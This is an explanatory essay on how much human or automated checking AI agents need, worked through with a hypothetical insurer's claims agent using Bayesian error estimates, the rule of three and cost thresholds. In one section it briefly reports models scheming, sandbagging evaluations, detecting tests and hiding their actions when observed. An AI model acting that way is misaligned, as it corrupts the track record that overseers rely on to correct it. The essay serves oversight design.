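# How Oversight of AI Systems Should Vary with Track Record and Overseer Expertise

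## What is being decided: who checks an AI system, how often and at what point

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does, with the power to correct, stop or restrict it. Overseers of older systems usually checked one output at a time, such as a risk score. AI agents have made the job larger. An AI agent, now usually built on a large language model (LLM), carries out a task of many steps with little human involvement, such as booking a trip, writing and running code, or deciding an insurance claim. Some of its work will be wrong, but an organisation gains from the agent only if staff do not redo all of that work. Reviewers therefore have to check part of it, and the organisation must decide how to use their limited hours.

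Checking everything is often not the safest choice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes the same point about design, warning that too many approval requests cancel out the benefit of delegating and can make each review worse.

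Regulation mostly doesn't specify how much to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) observes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, assumes that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it arrives. The paper argues that once the volume persistently exceeds their capacity, review becomes nominal, with someone clicking "approve" and doing little else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect more nominal review. Computing power keeps driving down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce experts and slow feedback. This is a model's prediction, not a measurement, but it explains why an organisation that never decides how much to check may drift into checking very little.

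### Four things an organisation can set

A hypothetical insurer whose AI agent reads claims and pays or refuses them can choose what share of the agent's decisions to check, and can vary that share by kind of claim. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or low in confidence. It also proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that load, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. So the insurer can also adjust the agent's pace.

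When to check is a separate choice. A *review* is a check made before an action takes effect, and an *audit* is a check made afterwards, usually on a sample. The review rate and the audit rate are the shares of cases that get each kind of check. A review can prevent the error, but it causes delay and requires a person who can keep up with the machine. An audit comes too late to prevent the error, but the insurer may still be able to repair the damage, and either way it learns something about the agent. How much the insurer can repair depends on whether the action is reversible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. A wrongly refused claim is fairly easy to put right a week later, but money paid to a fraudster is usually hard to recover.

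The insurer also decides what the agent may do without permission. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work, and for high-stakes work, access that lasts only as long as the immediate task and, where appropriate, requires a person's approval. They also suggest capping transaction value for agents that have not yet earned trust. Unlike a check, a cap on payment size prevents very large overpayments even when nobody is reviewing the agent's work, whatever the agent's reasoning was.

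Lastly, the insurer chooses who does the checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that organisations often spread over several people. An operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert takes the borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between the operators and the developers. To intervene, an overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. The overseer can also be another AI system. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitoring system is vulnerable to the same kinds of failure as the one it monitors.

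These choices trade off against one another. Tight permissions limit the damage a missed error can do, which reduces the need for review. A cheaper overseer allows more checks but may miss more in each. An organisation that debates only the percentage of cases to check has probably made the other three choices without considering them.

### Hidden type and hidden action

Economists have long studied delegation as a relation between a *principal*, the party that hands over a task, and an *agent*, the party that carries it out. Delegation goes wrong when the agent both has information the principal lacks and has different aims. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use the standard term *agency loss* for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the actual outcome.

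Even before the work starts, the principal does not know what kind of agent it is dealing with. Economists call the resulting problem *adverse selection* or, more plainly, "hidden type". In the textbook example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is good, but the buyer doesn't. Buyers will therefore pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market. Kolt notes that hiring has the same structure, because a candidate knows more about their own competence than the employer does.

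The principal also lacks information once the work is under way, because it cannot see what the agent is doing. This problem is called *moral hazard*, or "hidden action". Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner sees the gold but not the miner's effort. A miner who works hard makes a $2,000 find with probability 2/3 and a $500 find otherwise. If the miner shirks, the probability of the large find falls to 1/3. Under a flat wage the miner shirks, and the owner, who then pays as little as possible, expects $1,000. If the owner instead ties pay to the result, with $100 for a large find and nothing for a small one, hard work becomes worthwhile for the miner, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433 after the bonus.

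The insurer faces both problems. Before deployment, it does not know whether the agent can handle, say, disputed water damage. This is uncertainty about the agent's type, and testing can resolve much of it. After deployment, the insurer does not know whether the agent is working through each file or copying the repairer's estimate into the decision. This is uncertainty about the agent's actions, and past good conduct does not fully resolve it. If only the type were hidden, the insurer could largely stop checking once it had learned the type, at least until the agent or the work changed. When the agent's actions are hidden too, some checking has to continue.

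### Where the comparison with human agents fits poorly

The remedy in the gold mine example is pay, but AI agents normally aren't paid. Kolt considers the usual instruments (incentives, monitoring and penalties) and finds that each works poorly on AI agents. Bonuses rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and fines or prison terms would not affect them. One could in principle build a system that cares about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve, an irony Kolt takes from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence, which a bonus can't supply. Gabison and Xian (2025) argue in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that to realign an AI agent's incentives,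 the principal would have to understand what "motivates" it or else assume that it responds to incentives as people do.

Payment may still matter when the agent is an AI system. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend, and argues that billing by computational effort creates a severe moral hazard because the customer sees only the final output. The firm that sells the service presumably collects the payment, so the old problem may have moved from the agent to its vendor. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models play principals and agents, and concludes that their behaviour responds to contracts and to how observable their actions are. Responding to a contract in an experimental game is quite different from working harder for a bonus. The sensitivity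 to observation matters more here, because it gives a model a reason to hide its actions.

These authors differ on how far AI agents have aims of their own. Rauba and colleagues take recent evidence of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody assigned, as reason enough to apply the whole theory. Tomašev and colleagues, more cautiously, write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that frontier models in controlled settings have strategically underperformed on evaluations and detected when they were being tested. For a claims desk, ordinary incompetence is probably the more frequent source of error, but that is weak grounds for ruling out hidden aims.

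Another difference is that a firm can duplicate a single trained system as often as it likes, as Kolt notes, quoting earlier work on AI loyalty. An insurer with twenty human adjusters has twenty different types to learn about, but with twenty copies of one model it has only one, so evidence about the type builds up much faster. The copies also share the same faults, so they may well all misread the same policy clause in the same week, which twenty human adjusters are unlikely to do. Tomašev and colleagues warn more generally that too little diversity among agents makes their failures correlate. A new version of the model also replaces the entire staff at once. Gabison and Xian list instability among the flaws of LLM agents, meaning that even the same agent can behave differently when someone rephrases a prompt without changing its meaning.

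The principal may also be less capable than the agent. This already happens when people hire lawyers and engineers for skills they lack themselves, and the economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Kolt cites, concluded that such a principal can never check the agent's performance completely. AI makes this problem worse because of its speed and scale, and because developers often build a system specifically to outperform the people who will oversee it. Formal models of delegation don't help much here, because most assume that the principal reasons at least as well as the agent and knows every action open to it. The questions about type and action still apply reasonably well to AI, but results that depend on wages or on an all-knowing principal need new justification.

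### Track record, trust, stakes and expertise

Discussions of oversight often treat as one thing four things that can change independently. Two of these are track record and trust. A *track record* is the history of checked outcomes for a given system, version and kind of task. *Trust* is the overseer's current estimate of how likely the system is to act as wanted on a stated kind of task. Overseers infer trust from the record, so two of them can read the same record and reasonably trust the system to different degrees. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish reputation, which is public and verifiable, from trust, which is private. But they use "trust" both for the delegator's degree of belief in the agent and for the threshold the agent must reach before the delegator hands over a task. It helps to separate these two senses because the degree of belief should depend on the evidence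 and the threshold on the stakes.

*Stakes* are how much harm an error does, including whether anyone can undo it. An insurer may have equal reason to trust an agent with a claim for a cracked windscreen and one for a burnt-out house, but it should still check the house claim more closely. *Overseer expertise* is knowledge of the task's subject, here insurance claims, as distinct from experience with AI tools. It affects the chance that a check finds an error, but not how often the agent errs or how much harm an error does.

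Because all of this varies, a single fixed level of checking uses reviewers' time badly. Suppose the insurer reviews the same share of every kind of claim. Reviewers spend hours confirming correct decisions on windscreen claims, which the agent nearly always gets right, while most of its frequent errors on disputed injuries are in files that nobody opens. If reviewers spot errors about equally well in both kinds of claim, and the errors cost about the same, moving an hour of review from windscreens to injuries would save money without extra staff. The right rate also changes over time. A rate that suited the agent's first month will probably be too high after a long clean record, and too low in the week after a new version arrives. Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, the view in organisational research that no single structure is best everywhere, to argue that the level of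 oversight must not be static.

A fixed rate of checking is simple, an outsider can verify it, and it does not depend on an estimate of trust that may be wrong. It also offers no reward for looking good during a trial period. A rule that varies the checking, as regimes in medicine, vehicles and software already do, is worthwhile only if the better use of reviewers' time outweighs the loss of these advantages.

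### The claims agent in figures

The invented insurer's agent decides 1,000 claims a week. Four quantities describe the situation. The *error rate*, p, is the share of its decisions that are wrong before any correction. The *loss*, L, is what one uncaught error costs, and here it is $500. The *review cost*, c, is the price of one check, and the *catch rate*, d, is the probability that a check finds an error that is there. The last two depend on who does the checking:

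| Overseer | Cost of one check (c) | Catch rate (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims specialist | $10 | 90% |
| Generalist | $4 | 50% |

Whether a given check pays for itself depends on all four quantities together.

The example makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats every error as equally costly, whether the agent overpaid a claim or refused a valid one. It also assumes that a caught error costs nothing beyond the check, which is realistic for a review but optimistic for an audit. Overseers never overturn a correct decision in the example, and the catch rate stays the same however many files a reviewer opens in a day. The evidence on approval fatigue gives reason to doubt that last assumption.

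The insurer does not know p, so no value for it appears here. A vendor's test results may not hold for this insurer's policies and customers, and counting complaints would miss every claimant who was wrongly paid and did not complain. The insurer has to estimate p from decisions that someone has checked.

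## What a track record can show

For ordinary errors, a few hundred checked claims give the insurer a usable estimate of its agent's error rate, p. But even years of checks that find no errors provide little evidence about a kind of error that happens once in 100,000 claims. The estimate for ordinary errors can also be wrong if the insurer compiles the record carelessly or applies it to a new version of the agent.

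### From checked claims to an estimate

Bayesian updating combines an overseer's belief before seeing the evidence (the *prior*) with the evidence to produce an updated belief (the *posterior*). For an error rate, statisticians often express both beliefs as Beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, α and β, that work like counts of errors and correct decisions. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β). If the overseer then checks n decisions and finds k errors, they add k to α and n − k to β, so the posterior is Beta(α + k, β + n − k).

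Suppose the insurer starts from a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5% and carries as much weight as 20 checked claims with one error. Staff then check 200 claims picked at random and find 2 errors. The posterior is Beta(3, 217), with a mean of 3/220, or 1.4%. The prior raises the estimate slightly above the 1% that staff observed. An insurer with no opinion might have started from Beta(1, 1), which treats every error rate as equally likely. Its estimate would have been 1.5%, so after 200 checks the choice of prior hardly matters. That is reassuring because the prior for a new agent often rests on little more than benchmark scores. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, warn that these scores can be a weak guide to real-world performance. They define an agent's reputation as the updated belief about its type given its history,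 which is close to what trust means here.

The mean does not show how uncertain the estimate is. Under Beta(3, 217), there is a 5% chance that the rate exceeds about 2.8%, twice the mean, and a cautious insurer would plan for that higher rate. *LiSA* (2026) applies the same caution to an AI guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. The guardrail learns broad rules from reports of past cases and counts how often later feedback supports or contradicts each rule. It applies a rule only if the low end of the posterior for that rule's accuracy is above a threshold. With a flat prior, a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 has a 5% chance of being less than 37% accurate, while a rule that was right 50 times out of 50 has a 5% chance of being less than 94% accurate. The first rule has therefore earned much less reliance, although both have perfect records.

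So far the estimate counts only the errors that staff found. With a catch rate of d, the rate of found errors is p × d, so the insurer has to divide by d to recover p. If specialists with a 90% catch rate checked the claims, the estimate rises from 1.4% to about 1.5%. If generalists with a 50% catch rate checked them, it rises to about 2.7%. Weaker checking makes an agent's record look better, so an insurer that assumes its generalists catch as many errors as specialists would will underestimate the error rate by almost half. The insurer can measure the catch rate by adding claims with known errors to the queue and counting how many of them staff find.

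### The rule of three

A record without any errors needs different treatment, because an observed rate of zero is almost certainly too optimistic. If the true error rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance that n checked decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The overseer looks for the error rate at which a clean run of this length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

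For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After n clean checks, the overseer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. For example, after 300 clean checks, the overseer can claim with the same confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

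Suppose the insurer will tolerate a grave error, such as paying a very large fraudulent claim, only once in 100,000 claims. By the same rule, it needs 300,000 checked claims without such an error. If staff check all 1,000 claims that arrive each week, that takes 300 weeks, or nearly six years.

| Tolerated error rate | Clean checks needed | Time if staff check every claim | Time if staff check one in ten |
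|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 to 3 days | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 weeks | about 6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 6 years | about 58 years |

These figures assume that checks never miss a grave error. If checks catch only 90% of grave errors, the last row rises to about 333,000 clean checks, and if they catch 50%, to 600,000. If staff find one grave error, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the insurer needs roughly 474,000 checked claims to support the same conclusion, even with perfect checking.

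### Failures too rare for testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once every ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years.

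Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long to show that a program is extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six real programs. Even on the generous assumption that the trend would continue, they found that reaching just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and developers remove them first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability by less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

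Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a stretch of perfect operation should expect only even odds of another stretch of the same length without failure. After 100,000 clean claims, an insurer with nothing else to go on should therefore think it as likely as not that a grave error will occur in the next 100,000. To justify much more confidence, an observer needs strong beliefs from elsewhere. In one of their examples, testers who run a program for 1,000 hours and want even odds that it will survive a million essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before they start.

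Autonomous cars raise the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used the formula behind the rule of three to calculate that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, if it were close to that of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

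One partial solution is to count something more common. Kalra and Paddock note that a few million miles would be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes. Bishop (2016) argues in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to their report, that crashes may be the better measure anyway, since seat belts and airbags will go on preventing many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of their graph, a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. The insurer could similarly count overpayments of any size as a stand-in for disastrous ones. But this works only if the common and rare errors have related causes. An agent that makes few arithmetic mistakes may still be easy to fool with a forged invoice.

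The other option is to test faster. Butler and Finelli allow that a system may be testable after all if it receives inputs rarely but testers can run it quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrinks to 1.32 years. The claims agent is somewhat similar, since the insurer could run it on hundreds of thousands of old claims in a short time. But someone still has to judge whether each answer is right, and 333,000 specialist checks at $10 each would cost about $3.3 million. Old human decisions could serve as a cheaper answer key, but they contain errors too, probably at a rate far above one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the point more generally in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, writing that fast simulation has made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the method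 for judging the answers is trustworthy.

The level of reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget, so no single numerical limit applies to every case. For example, an insurer that tolerates one error in 1,000 claims can demonstrate that a system meets that standard if it is willing to wait for enough claims.

### Expanding in steps

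Organisations that cannot prove in advance that a system is safe enough often start using it on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out when this practice is sound. They ask for a stated probability of getting through a limited amount of future operation without a mishap, such as 90% over the next year, rather than a proven long-run failure rate. The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation that stays within the accepted risk, and each further stretch of safe operation extends it.

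By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer without prior opinions, the chance that the next m claims are all clean after n clean claims is about n/(n + m). This chance is 90% when m = n/9, so after nine weeks and 9,000 clean claims, the insurer's horizon for grave errors is 1,000 claims, or one more week. If that week is also clean, the horizon grows to about 1,111 claims. But if the insurer then doubles the agent's workload to 2,000 claims a week, those 1,111 claims will last little more than half a week. Bishop and colleagues find the same effect for vehicles, where the horizon in calendar time lengthens more slowly for a growing fleet than for one of constant size. A decision-maker can keep the risk within bounds by controlling the rate of growth.

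This method still needs a long record to show that failures are rare. Using a cautious form of Bayesian inference, Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million fatality-free miles could replace the 275 million, but only for someone who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. Small risks also add up over repeated steps. In the insurer's case, each step carries a 10% chance of a grave error, and there is only an even chance of getting from 9,000 clean claims to 18,000 without one. Expanding in steps therefore makes sense when the organisation could survive the error it is risking, for instance because a cap limits what the agent can pay out.

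Early safe operation is still worth more than the rule of three alone suggests, because a system much worse than expected would probably have failed early. Strigini (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have one on about one flight in a hundred. A passenger on a brand-new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. A model that bad would have only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 flights without an accident. By Bayes' rule, 1,000 accident-free flights therefore reduce the passenger's risk to about 1.5 in ten million.

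The drop is so steep because the example has only two kinds of aircraft. An aircraft model with one accident in 100,000 flights would pass the same trial 99% of the time, so a short clean run does little to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. But a badly mistaken certification is a realistic possibility. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the assessment before operation was badly wrong.

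### Counting the reviewers' work as the agent's

All of these calculations assume that the record describes the agent's own performance. When reviewers correct its mistakes before they take effect, some of the good decisions in the insurer's files are really the reviewers'. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) separates *raw support*, the share of an agent's outputs that were right before correction, from *corrected support*, the share that were right after it. In a worked example, raw support is 0.667 and the corrector catches 70% of the errors, so corrected support is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70, or 0.90. The ratio of corrected to raw support, called the *masking index*, is 1.35. Azevedo concludes that a decision about how much authority to give an agent must rest on its success rate before correction.

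The 35% figure probably overstates the problem in that example. The agent's true skill is 0.80, and the ratio measured against that would be about 1.18. The raw figure is lower than the true skill because the model lets old evidence fade and, in this version, counts whatever has faded as no support. Azevedo, an independent researcher, tests the framework on synthetic simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow. The numbers are therefore best read as illustrations, but the distinction between raw and corrected success doesn't depend on them.

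The masking index can also look harmless when an agent is usually right, even if the problem is serious. Suppose the claims agent gets 5% of claims wrong, and specialists review every claim and catch 90% of the errors. After review, 0.5% of claims are still wrong. The masking index is 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05, which seems negligible. But if the insurer mistakes the 0.5% for the agent's own error rate and stops the reviews, the share of claims with uncaught errors will rise tenfold, to 5%. To avoid this, the insurer has to store the agent's original decision alongside the final one and count errors in the original.

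### Overruled decisions

A stored decision helps only if someone learns whether it was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse a person who supervises a machine on high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor mainly wants to get the present case right, but also updates a belief about the machine after finding out whether its advice was correct. That is possible only if the supervisor decides to act. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it, there is no tissue to examine, and the case adds nothing to the machine's record.

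In this model, the supervisor may never find out whether the machine is better than they are, and may keep overruling it regularly without ever dismissing it altogether. The supervisor may also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, points out that people who keep overriding an algorithm are not necessarily prejudiced against it, because the way their work is set up can prevent them from learning how good it is. The result is mathematical, so it doesn't show how often real supervisors get stuck like this.

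When a claims specialist overrides an AI agent, the insurer may not find out which of them was right. If the specialist refuses a payment the agent approved, the claimant may complain, and the dispute may show who was right. If the specialist pays a claim the agent refused, the claimant has no reason to complain, so nobody checks the specialist's decision. An insurer that then counts every override as an error by the agent is assuming that the specialist is always right. It would get a better record by sending a random sample of the disagreements to another specialist who doesn't know which decision was the agent's.

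### Cases that do not represent the work

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can perform very differently at different sites. For the insurer, the mix of claims is a large part of the environment. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 weekly claims are for windscreens, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 100 are for disputed injuries, with an error rate of 10%. If the mix shifts to 700 and 300, the overall error rate rises from 1.45% to 3.35%, even though the agent's error rate on each type of claim is unchanged.

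It therefore makes sense to keep a separate record for each kind of claim. *CUBICS* (2026) takes this approach with machine-learning components in vehicles and other safety-relevant systems, estimating a failure probability for each situation instead of one average. Each record then contains less evidence. A random sample of 200 claims would include only about 20 disputed injuries. If staff found 2 errors among those 20, the same Beta(1, 19) prior would give an estimate of 7.5%, with considerable uncertainty. The insurer can compensate by checking extra injury claims, as long as it doesn't pool them with the rest as if they were one random sample. Checking only files that look suspicious makes the agent seem worse than it is.

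Cases can also be so similar that they hardly count as separate evidence. Three hundred windscreen claims from one hailstorm test the agent on nearly the same problem 300 times, yet the rule of three would treat them as 300 independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor drops the assumption of independence. This makes little difference early in testing, but as clean tests accumulate, the usual calculation, which assumes independence, moves towards certainty. In the limit, it can give the most optimistic conclusion compatible with the assessor's beliefs. Without that assumption, a long clean run can eventually even reduce justified confidence, because it may suggest that the tests were too alike to reveal failures.

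Systems that may contain no faults are an exception. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the assessor of a simple nuclear protection system starts out 70% confident that it has no faults, and in that case clean tests can't undermine confidence. Nobody could reasonably start out that confident about an agent built on a large language model.

Even a well-chosen sample goes out of date. Fraudsters change their methods and the insurer rewrites its policies, so last year's correct decisions become a poorer guide to next month's. Azevedo's model therefore reduces the weight of old records at a steady rate, and the estimate moves back towards the prior unless new checks replace them. In the example above, new evidence arrives five times as fast as old evidence fades, so with a neutral prior of 0.50, the estimate for an agent whose true skill is 0.80 settles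 at 0.75. Faster fading reveals a decline in performance sooner, but it discards useful evidence when nothing has changed. None of these corrections helps if the agent behaves well only when it expects a check.

### New versions and new kinds of claim

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample from the process that the assessor wants to predict, but it is still relevant, though somewhat less so. They suggest splitting the argument into the evidence that the old system was reliable and a separate probability that the new one is no worse.

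That probability should depend on what changed. If the insurer keeps the same agent and adds an independent monitor that can only block payments, we have very good reason to think that wrongful payments won't increase. Wrongful refusals might, so the old record on refusals is weaker evidence about the new system. If the developers fix known bugs, the new system is probably better, but fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues would look at how often this has happened in similar circumstances.

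Replacing the underlying language model changes far more than a bug fix does, and the insurer often can't inspect the change, so the vendor's history of earlier updates may be its best guide. According to Littlewood and Strigini, after n successes in n independent attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, five good updates in a row justify about 86% confidence in the sixth, leaving a one in seven chance that it makes the system worse.

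A small chance of a bad update can account for most of the expected error rate. Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that the new version errs at the old rate of 1.4%, but sees a 10% chance that it errs on 20% of claims. The expected error rate is then about 3.3%, more than twice the old figure. If the first 20 checked claims are all correct, the probability of the bad case falls from 10% to about 0.2%. But 20 correct claims would hardly distinguish a 3% error rate from the old 1.4%, which would take several hundred new checks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later research on evolving vehicles, which finds that operating data from before a change can strengthen claims about the changed system while new data are scarce.

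The same reasoning applies when the agent stays the same and the work changes. Salako and colleagues describe one case in which a record transfers well, when the agent moves from a harder environment to an easier one. If the old work contained more of the kinds of case that cause failures, and each kind is as difficult as before, the failure rate in the new work should be no higher. Overseers could then move an agent with a good record on disputed injury claims to simpler ones with some confidence. This depends on knowing which cases are hard for the agent, which may not be the ones people find hard.

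No such argument supports moving from easy claims to difficult ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, and observe that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Nobody seems to have one for insurance claims either. An insurer that moves its agent from windscreen claims to disputed injury claims should probably start again from something like its original Beta(1, 19) prior, or from a more pessimistic one.

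## How much to check as trust grows

With an estimate of the agent's error rate, the insurer can work out whether a check is worth its cost. The agent's decision is wrong with probability p, a check then finds the error with probability d, and finding it saves L. The expected saving is p × d × L, so the insurer should check a claim when

p × d × L > c, which is the same as p > c/(d × L).

A check by the claims specialist saves more than it costs when the error rate is above 10/(0.9 × 500), or about 2.2%. At 5%, the mean of the insurer's original prior, a check costs $10 and saves $22.50 on average. At the later estimate of about 1.5%, it saves a little under $7 on average, so the insurer loses about $3 per check.

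The insurer can apply this rule without knowing the catch rate. Since p × d is the rate at which checks find errors, the insurer only has to compare that rate with c/L, which is 2%. If specialists find more than one error in every 50 claims they check, the checks save more than they cost.

### One threshold, several kinds of claim

An average error rate can hide the claims that most need checking. In the earlier mix of 900 windscreen claims (0.5% wrong) and 100 disputed injury claims (10% wrong), the average was 1.45%, so an insurer that applied the rule to it would check nothing.

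| Weekly policy | Cost of checks | Escaped errors | Loss from escaped errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 14.5 | $7,250 | $7,250 |
| Check everything | $10,000 | 1.45 | $725 | $10,725 |
| Check injury claims only | $1,000 | 5.5 | $2,750 | $3,750 |

Checking everything is the most expensive policy, and checking only the injury claims costs about half as much as checking nothing.

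The other quantities also vary by kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks differ in verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to check the outcome. Software can compare a payment with the policy limit for a fraction of a cent, so that check is worth running on every claim, whatever the record. Deciding whether an injury is genuine takes a specialist's time. Risk also varies within a category, and some of it appears only while the agent is working. *Agent-Native Applications* therefore combines mandatory review of actions that the designer lists in advance with review that the coordinating software triggers when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

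### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that catching an error saves the whole loss, which is often false for audits. If the insurer recovers 60% of an overpayment on average, the threshold rises to 3.7%. If a fraudster has vanished with the money, an audit recovers nothing, and only a review before payment could have prevented the loss.

A low catch rate also raises the threshold. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who look only at an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors, and that oversight has to cover the process while it runs. If a specialist who sees only the final decision catches 45% of errors instead of 90%, the threshold doubles to 4.4%. The higher threshold means that this kind of check is poor value, not that the agent is safer, so the insurer should improve the check or restrict what the agent may do.

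Reviewers also sometimes overturn correct decisions. If they do this to a share f of them, at a cost of F each time, a check is worthwhile only when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F.

If f is 1% and F is $500, the threshold rises from 2.2% to 3.3%. If f is 3%, it rises to 5.4%. As an agent improves, a larger share of the decisions reviewers see are correct, so false alarms matter most for agents with good records.

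The last assumption is that reviewers have time for every worthwhile check. Suppose the specialists can handle only 60 claims a week, and there are enough injury claims to fill that time. Each check of an injury claim saves $45 on average. Checking a different claim means losing that $45 as well as paying $10 in wages, so other kinds of claim are worth checking only if their error rate exceeds 10%. An organisation short of reviewers should rank its cases by expected saving per hour and work down the list.

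Overload can also lower the catch rate. If reviewing all 1,000 claims tired the specialists so much that they caught only 50% of errors, they would find about 7 errors a week. They would find 9 if they reviewed only the 100 injury claims and caught 90% of the errors in them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 proposed actions by coding agents. An automated guard sent the riskier actions to a simulated reviewer, who was perfectly reliable for the first 50 and then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent 72% of the actions. Turan, an independent researcher, assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so an organisation can't use the simulation to find its own limit.

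### What an overseer loses by not checking

Under the basic rule, the insurer should stop checking an agent once its estimated error rate falls below 2.2%. But without new checks, the estimate stays the same even if the agent or the claims change, and the insurer may not notice when the actual error rate rises back above the threshold.

To estimate how long a system can run before someone has to intervene, Azevedo divides the margin between its expected quality and the minimum acceptable quality by the rate at which quality declines. If the claims agent's error rate starts at 1.5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it crosses the threshold after about seven weeks. In Azevedo's simulations, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%. A bigger problem is that the insurer can measure the rate of decline only by continuing to check, and a new model version can suddenly change the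 error rate.

A check therefore has two benefits: it may catch an error in the claim at hand, and it provides information that may improve later decisions. The basic rule includes only the first benefit.

Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that the agent errs on 1% of claims, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate has risen to 10%. The expected rate is 1.9%, just below the threshold. If specialists check 50 random claims anyway, the checks cost $500 and prevent $427.50 in losses on average, for a net cost of $72.50. If the specialists find two or more errors, the insurer will check all 1,000 claims the following week.

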